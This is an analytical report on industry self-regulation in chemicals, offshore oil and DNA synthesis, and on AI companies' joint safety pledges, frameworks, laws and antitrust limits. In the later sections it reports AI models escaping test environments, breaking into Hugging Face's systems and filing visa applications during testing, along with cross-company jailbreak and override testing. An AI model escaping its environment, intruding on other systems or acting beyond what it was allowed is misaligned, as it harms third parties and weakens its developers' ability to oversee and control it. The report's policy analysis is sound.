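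The largest gap between nuclear power and AI is in enforcement. Philadelphia Electric could not reopen Peach Bottom without the NRC's permission, and a utility outside INPO would struggle to buy insurance. The White House accord has no comparable means of enforcement, so an AI developer could release its model even if inspectors gave it a grade of 5.

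## Why did self-regulation fall short in chemicals, offshore oil and DNA synthesis?

Three other industries tried to regulate themselves with much weaker backing than the nuclear utilities had. Chemical makers wrote a safety code without penalties. Offshore oil companies set up a safety body that many never joined. Companies that make DNA to order agreed to check for dangerous sequences, but some of their competitors did not. All three efforts did some good, but none reliably restrained the companies that most needed restraint.

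### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident hurt chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

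Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later and required every member to take part. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

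Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never had. A member of its board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox attribute the lack of penalties partly to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other. The association was also poorly prepared to regulate its members, because it had spent more than a century protecting them from regulation.

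Outsiders found it hard to learn what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for broken rules. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

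### Did members pollute less?

Supporters of the programme thought it could work without penalties, because leading companies would embarrass the laggards and teach them better methods. Sceptics thought careless companies would join to avoid scrutiny. If every member displays the same label, regulators and neighbours find it harder to tell which ones deserve it.

King and Lenox tested these predictions using the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Under a stricter method, which relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period,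 this difference was no longer statistically significant, but neither method showed any benefit from membership.

Such comparisons can mislead because companies choose whether to join, a problem called self-selection. If companies struggling with pollution were more likely to join, members would look bad even if the programme was helping them. If companies joined because they were already planning to clean up, a useless programme would look effective.

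Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at a given plant. In their example, pressure from regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure would not itself change what the Louisiana plant emits. If plants enrolled for such reasons became cleaner than similar plants outside, the difference could be credited to the programme. They also used a company's membership of the trade association before the programme existed. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant passes the new technology to its others, although they found no sign of this in their statistical checks.

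The study covered 1,523 firms with 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and measured pollution intensity as toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. On average, membership in the programme did not reduce pollution intensity. The likely range for the effect ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. In several versions of the analysis, members' pollution intensity rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. That would cancel about a year of progress, since the average plant was improving by 6 percent a year.

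The evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker than the evidence that it did not reduce pollution by a worthwhile amount, because the increases were statistically significant only by a lenient test. Li and colleagues still cite the version published in 2013 as finding that membership made pollution worse. Possible reasons are that regulators paid less attention to plants in the programme, or that companies treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

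#### Accidents

The programme may have done better at preventing accidents, which were why it was created. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the effect was less than a quarter as large. They still put the savings at $180 million a year.

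The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies mainly acted in their own interest. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, so a company gains by learning how to prevent one. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Sharing knowledge helped where companies already wanted to improve, but the programme had no way to make them act against their own interest for other people's benefit.

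The chemical industry's self-regulatory programme did protect its reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the companies formed the programme. This was good for the members, but it also left them with less of the motive that had led nuclear utilities to watch each other. If a code reassures the public before the companies have become safer, they have less to fear and so less reason to enforce it.

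#### What certification changed

In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification starting in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass for the first time and had to renew every three years. Two studies have compared how members and non-members changed after 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. An earlier version had pointed to a reduction, so the result may depend on the method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. But serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of that study had only 150 over 16 years, so it could have missed a moderate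 improvement.

These results suggest that an independent auditor is not enough to make self-regulation work. Responsible Care's auditors certified management practices, so a plant could keep excellent records, hold every required meeting and still emit as much as before. Audits also do little to deter companies if doing badly has no consequences, and as late as 2014 Li and colleagues wrote that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs both well-informed outsiders and penalties, but the programme added only outside auditors.

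### An INPO for oil

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blowout killed eleven workers and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. A presidential commission found that BP and its contractors had made decisions that saved time and money without fully understanding the dangers. Halliburton, for example, had supplied cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

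The commission believed drilling could be safer. In *Changing Business as Usual*, it pointed out that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It wanted the industry to set up a safety institute, modelled on the nuclear utilities' inspection body, INPO, to work alongside a stronger government regulator.

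Oil companies had some of the same reasons to cooperate as the utilities. BP's blowout led to a drilling moratorium that hurt companies that had nothing to do with BP. The companies also had experts whom the government could not afford to hire. And because the seabed belongs to the public, the government could make membership of the institute a condition of drilling there. The commission recommended that companies taking on new leases either join the institute or agree to audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023).

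But the commission also expected difficulties. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while oil companies keep moving into new waters with new equipment. Oil companies were also more likely than nuclear operators to worry that an inspector from a competitor would learn something valuable. And the industry ranged from global companies to small independents and specialist contractors, so nobody could bring together everyone responsible.

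#### Why not the American Petroleum Institute?

The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote safety standards for the industry. It had deep technical knowledge, and the Interior Department had turned many of its standards into regulations. But the API was also the industry's main lobbying group, and it regularly opposed safety rules that would raise its members' costs. For years it resisted a rule requiring every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. The government introduced that rule only after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach.

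The commission concluded that lobbying had damaged the standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could already meet. Because the government relied on these standards, its regulations were weak too. For example, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement in a well. The commission called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" and wrote that the new institute had to be kept separate from API.

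API set up the new body anyway, forming the Center for Offshore Safety with other industry groups after the spill. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, called for an independent safety organisation with no lobbying role (Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016)). The Academies suggested separating the center from API and requiring every offshore company to join, WorkBoat reported. About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors were working in the Gulf at the time. The center's director replied that it had already put several of the recommendations into practice, and that "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016)).

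#### How the center has performed

Since 2013, the center has circulated anonymous reports of what went wrong in accidents and why, so that companies can learn from each other, according to Holmes, who works there. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal regulator of offshore drilling, credits the center with strengthening companies' safety management and influencing the industry's culture.

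The same blog is much more critical of the center's safety figures. Members accounted for 78 percent of the hours worked offshore in 2024, but only two drilling contractors belonged, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them. Several smaller operators were not members either, including the company with by far the most safety violations that year. The center reported 3 work-related deaths between 2020 and 2024, while government data showed 12. Most of the deaths missing from its 2022 count came from a single helicopter crash on a non-member's platform. The center also left out a death in 2024 during work for one of its own members.

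Offshore work has become safer since 2010, according to a 2023 review by the National Academies. But the review found "little evidence" that companies were working together to improve safety culture, Safety+Health reported. Meanwhile, the government set up a new safety agency and made safety management systems compulsory, so the center can claim only part of the improvement, and nobody has measured how much.

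### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Most orders are harmless, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses, and a skilled laboratory can rebuild certain viruses from pieces. A Canadian team showed this by recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. Earlier, in 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA to his home, and the supplier did not notice what it was.

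Companies then disagreed over how carefully to check orders. Some wanted a human expert to examine any order that resembled a dangerous sequence. In 2009 two large producers, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a faster and cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a fixed list. After critics objected, the two companies joined three competitors that November in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to compare each gene order with a database of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, check the customer's identity and keep records for eight years.

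The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes. The rest belongs mostly to smaller companies, some of which screen voluntarily. The original protocol also left out short strands of DNA, which a skilled customer can join together. Laboratories can now buy machines to make their own DNA, so they may never place an order that anyone could check.

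#### How non-members can undercut members

Screening costs money because experts have to examine the matches, most of which turn out to be innocent. If a company refers one order in 50 to a biologist who charges $100 per review, these reviews add an average of $2 to each order. A customer buying a $500 gene would hardly notice, but $2 is a tenth of the price of a $20 fragment. So as DNA gets cheaper, a competitor that skips the checks gains a larger advantage. It can also deliver sooner and spare customers some irritating questions. Free screening software reduces the cost, but someone still has to investigate the matches and turn business away.

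Members' checks also have gaps. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 suppliers, including members of the consortium, had sent them. The fragments were legal to sell and harmless separately, but the test showed that a determined buyer could get past many companies' screening.

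Companies have cooperated better on fixing the screening software, which they could do without giving up sales. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with DNA suppliers and software makers on a fix, and the improved programs caught most of the redesigned sequences.

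#### Government rules

American guidance on screening has been voluntary since 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. This would have reversed the commercial incentive, because a company that skipped screening would have lost some of its best customers. But in May 2025, around the time the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

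At the start of 2026, American companies still had no general legal duty to screen. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill directing the Commerce Department to require it. The European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Either measure would put careful and careless suppliers in its territory under the same rule, although buyers could still look elsewhere.

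### Which weakness did the damage?

The three programmes had different weaknesses, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have helped another.

| | Responsible Care | Center for Offshore Safety | Gene Synthesis Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Companies outside can still drill | Companies outside can still sell DNA |
| Outside checks | None until 2005, then audits of management practices | No independent audit of members' incident reports | No routine public testing of members |
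| Coverage | Most of the industry's output, but about a third of plants | 78% of hours worked, but few drilling contractors | About 80% of capacity, by its own estimate |
| Cost of compliance | Low, since companies set their own targets | High when a safety check delays drilling | Low per order, but a growing share of the price |

Self-regulation in chemicals fell short mainly because it lacked sanctions. The programme covered most of the industry's output and eventually had outside auditors, but members had little to lose by polluting as before. Certification might have worked if auditors had measured emissions and the association had expelled the worst performers. But the threat of expulsion would have influenced companies only if customers, insurers or regulators cared about membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," gave INPO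 that kind of support.

The main problem in offshore oil was that the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), controlled the safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety. API had opposed compulsory safety systems for years and was unlikely to build an organisation with the power to discipline its own members. The center's coverage had gaps partly because the government didn't make membership a condition of drilling. Sanctions were available because the government owned the oil, but nobody tied them to the center.

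Self-regulation in DNA synthesis depends most on the share of suppliers that take part. If chemical companies with four-fifths of the industry's output halved their pollution, total pollution would fall by about 40 percent even if the rest changed nothing. But if four-fifths of DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, the buyer can still go to one of the others. The consortium makes such a purchase slower and more likely to attract attention, which helps a lot against an amateur but cannot stop a patient buyer who knows which suppliers to try.

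An agreement between AI companies would share this last problem, since a single developer outside it could cause the catastrophe. Complying would also cost the companies more than the consortium's rules cost a DNA supplier, which spends a few dollars per order and perhaps loses an occasional customer.

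## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they made together?

AI companies have mostly kept the joint promises that required little sacrifice. They have been slower to keep promises that require outside scrutiny, and they have added exceptions to promises that could force them to hold back a model.

### Sharing information

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which they work together on safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI did not. The forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. Its members and several charitable donors created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

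In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that let people get round a model's safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. The forum does not publish what its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning from one company has changed what another did.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported the best-known result so far, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help each other detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by training on the models' answers. Stopping this copying has some safety value, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' revenue, so they would have had reason to cooperate on it even without a public mission.

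Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reached beyond their test environments, so sharing information has not stopped members from having similar accidents. The companies have not published enough to show whether the first one to have such an accident warned the others in time. Nuclear utilities failed to warn each other in time before the Three Mile Island accident.

### Testing each other's models

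OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. For the tests, they gave each other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack or making drugs. But OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did as well as or better than Claude Opus 4 in most tests. Most models from both companies agreed too readily with users, including some who seemed deluded.

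OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at obeying a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models refused much less often and made more mistakes.

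Each company published some results that flattered its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible. A rival's tests can also reveal problems that a company's own staff have stopped looking for. However, both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Each company had also designed its tests around its own models, so small differences in the scores mean little.

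The exchange showed that competitors can test each other's models without revealing how they train them. It also depended on goodwill. Around the time of the tests, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Neither company had promised to repeat the exercise, and Google, Meta and xAI did not take part.

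### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Other promises covered labelling AI-made content, publishing what models can and cannot do, and researching harms to society. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

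*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

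A zero in this study means a company had published nothing that earned a point, so it could have had good security without disclosing it. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, because details of their defences could help a thief. But they could have let an outside expert inspect those defences and publish a verdict. A rival has little reason to spend more on its own security in response to a promise that nobody can check.

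A company can also score well for describing tests it carried out badly. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report based on OpenAI's emails. According to that report, executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff had raised concerns months before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

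Some of the promised outside testing happened. In late 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published what they found. The companies decided what access to give the institutes and did not need their approval to release the models.

### The Seoul pledges of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to say at what point the risks from a model would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

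By December 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, some of which were late. xAI brought only a draft to the February summit, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and released its Grok 4 model in July, a month before publishing the final framework. Google had a framework but published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

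The published frameworks also fall well short of risk management standards in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from those industries. The criteria included whether a company had set a measurable limit on acceptable risk and whether someone independent checked its decisions. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a lot by learning from each other.

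These grades measure written policies against a standard that the companies had not agreed to, and some companies may do more than they write down. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, also considers conduct in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. Although the institute has its own position on AI, its finding about those plans agrees with the companies' own statements that nobody yet knows how to control such AI reliably.

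### What if a rival does not keep up?

The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development, but the leading companies' own frameworks do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might lower its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

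Under its framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of some protections depends on whether other companies adopt similar ones. The company says these measures do much less for society if only one developer uses them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger point without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how dangerous the situation was and to press the American government to regulate.

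Whether that reasoning holds depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. If one powerful model will help anybody, strict safeguards on the others achieve little. Theft is partly similar, since a thief can steal a powerful model from the least secure company that has one.

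But the reasoning fails if the danger is that a company will lose control of its own AI, because each company's system then adds a separate risk. Suppose three companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if they are careful and 5 percent if they are not. With one careless company, the total risk is about 7 percent. If the other two become careless in response, it doubles to about 14 percent. OpenAI's third condition should rule out such a response, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

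#### Conditional commitments or a way to loosen together?

At their best, these clauses are conditional commitments that discourage a company from skipping its safeguards, because its rivals may soon do the same. They also make the rest of a framework easier to believe, because few investors or rivals would expect a company to hold back a model for years while a competitor sold a similar one without safeguards.

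A conditional promise also needs to oblige a company to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved, but none of the three companies spelled out how it would do so. Nor did they name an outside judge of whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though a company under pressure to release a model has an obvious reason to decide that they are not.

Honest mistakes could also lead companies to loosen their safeguards one after another. Suppose each of three companies judges its two rivals once a year, and each judgement has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a rival's safeguards inadequate. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year is 47 percent. A company that responds by weakening its own safeguards then gives the others a reason to weaken theirs.

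OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful part of its clause, because a rival that OpenAI had misjudged could then object. The companies could improve on this by letting an outside evaluator decide whether the condition had been met. They could also make any loosening expire after a few months unless the evaluator renewed it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was the strictest promise any leading developer had made.

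The promise did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. These included filters that cost money to run and block some users' requests. But shortly before the release, when its security standard was about to apply, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by some employees. Anthropic considered that risk small.

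In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

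One reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models was less clear than it had hoped, so the company often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. And it had expected governments to make such rules compulsory for everyone, but the American government had not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

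A company in an assurance game would give these reasons after losing confidence that its rivals would restrain themselves. But the same reasons applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals and no law restrained them. The difference since then was that keeping the promise might soon become expensive. Rivals can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's other promises, and those of companies with weaker policies, will also last only until they become expensive.

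The new policy is more open than the old one. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that the public can judge it against. A rival could learn more from such reports than from a promise to pause that Anthropic might not have kept. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining also shows that it can still slow down without being obliged to, but its competitors could not have counted on that in advance.

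The Seoul promise has become hard to interpret. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised there not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable. But the text lets companies set their own thresholds, so each could argue that a risk becomes tolerable if a rival would create it anyway. On that reading, the promise would not restrain a company whose rivals are willing to build dangerous models, which is the situation it was written for.

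### The White House accord

By September 2026, a series of accidents had made new promises politically attractive. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino reports that, besides setting up the four layers of control and audit described earlier, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

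President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalties for breaking it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* points out that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and to keep the findings secret. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, or ignore a strict one, without its rivals finding out.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards an industry standard that left other questions open. But Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard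 research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the danger.

Under the accord, an AI company's auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's controls work, which the chemical industry's certification scheme did not require. For example, an auditor could try to make a model escape from a test environment. The result would be useful to the company even if it stayed secret, and Gan's model of the accord suggests that audits could lower the risk without slowing the race. But the accord sets no standard that an AI model must meet, so a company can fail an honest audit and still release the model.

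#### Signs of implementation

The government has followed up on the accord more actively than it did on the 2023 pledges. In October, an Anthropic model that was being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this prompted the first action by the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Days later, the task force adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

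On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates for all four layers.

| Layer | What a company must have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal checks | A team that tests the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside audit | An external auditor or evaluator | December 31, 2026 |
| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | January 31, 2027 |

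LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which described the accord as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Hiring an auditor is easy to confirm but shows little about the audit, so the first real evidence about the accord will come in 2027, if anyone publishes it.

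The accord may have the least effect on the companies that warn most about catastrophe, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level safety committees and teams that test their models. Most of the new work should fall on companies that had done less. That would narrow the gap in safety practices between competitors, which is the purpose of a common standard. However, no Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which also train large models.

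Secrecy has weakened other recent agreements. In August 2026 the American government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not make it public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Developers cannot follow a standard they have not seen, and customers and journalists cannot complain when a company breaks a secret one.

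Companies also keep making new pledges before anyone has tested the old ones. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The companies promised to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse could not establish whether the principles are binding. They are so general that it would be hard to show that a company had broken them.

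### Which promises does the law now enforce?

Governments have turned parts of the voluntary pledges into law, mainly the promises to publish a safety framework and report accidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
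| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

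The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The code's commitments go beyond the American laws by including independent outside evaluations of companies' most capable models, with some exceptions.

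California's law makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The state's attorney general can now ask a court to decide the dispute, which before the law took effect would have been a matter of OpenAI's reputation.

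California's law lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state therefore enforces honesty about safeguards but sets no minimum standard for them. OpenAI could lower its requirements under its rival clause and still comply with the law. Companies may also respond to the law by writing vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

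The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out the ban.

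Even a small fine can matter if it leads to other costs. California's law also provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which can give evidence to people suing a company. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on a California law against computer intrusion and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. If such suits succeed, carelessness will become more expensive for every developer, which would reduce the gain from racing alone.

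Enforcement also helps companies that want to be careful. A developer that voluntarily discloses an embarrassing incident may lose customers to one that stays silent, but if both have to report, neither gains by hiding incidents. This only works if the laws survive, and Republicans in Congress have tried to override state rules on AI. The House passed a moratorium on them in May 2025, which did not become law, and its supporters tried again that November through a defence bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025).

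OpenAI proposed a different solution in June 2026, when it published a plan for federal legislation based on recent and pending state laws. It called this approach "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). One national rule would be simpler for OpenAI than several state ones, and it would bind competitors that had promised less. It could also prevent states from adding stricter rules later, so its value for safety would depend on whether Congress set a minimum standard for safeguards or only required companies to publish their own standards.

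## Is it legal for competitors to agree to slow down?

American law lets any AI company slow down on its own and probably lets competitors share most of their safety research. An agreement to slow down together is much riskier, because one of the main purposes of antitrust law is to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. No court has yet ruled on such an agreement between AI companies.

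### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning a plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made one. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group, and the companies' reasons for making them don't matter.

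Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

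Suppose two AI companies both plan to release a better model in March, then agree to wait until September. For six months, their customers pay the same price for older models, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other. This is true whether the companies agreed to wait for safety or to avoid competing. If they instead share a method for detecting deception in their models, both can still release in March.

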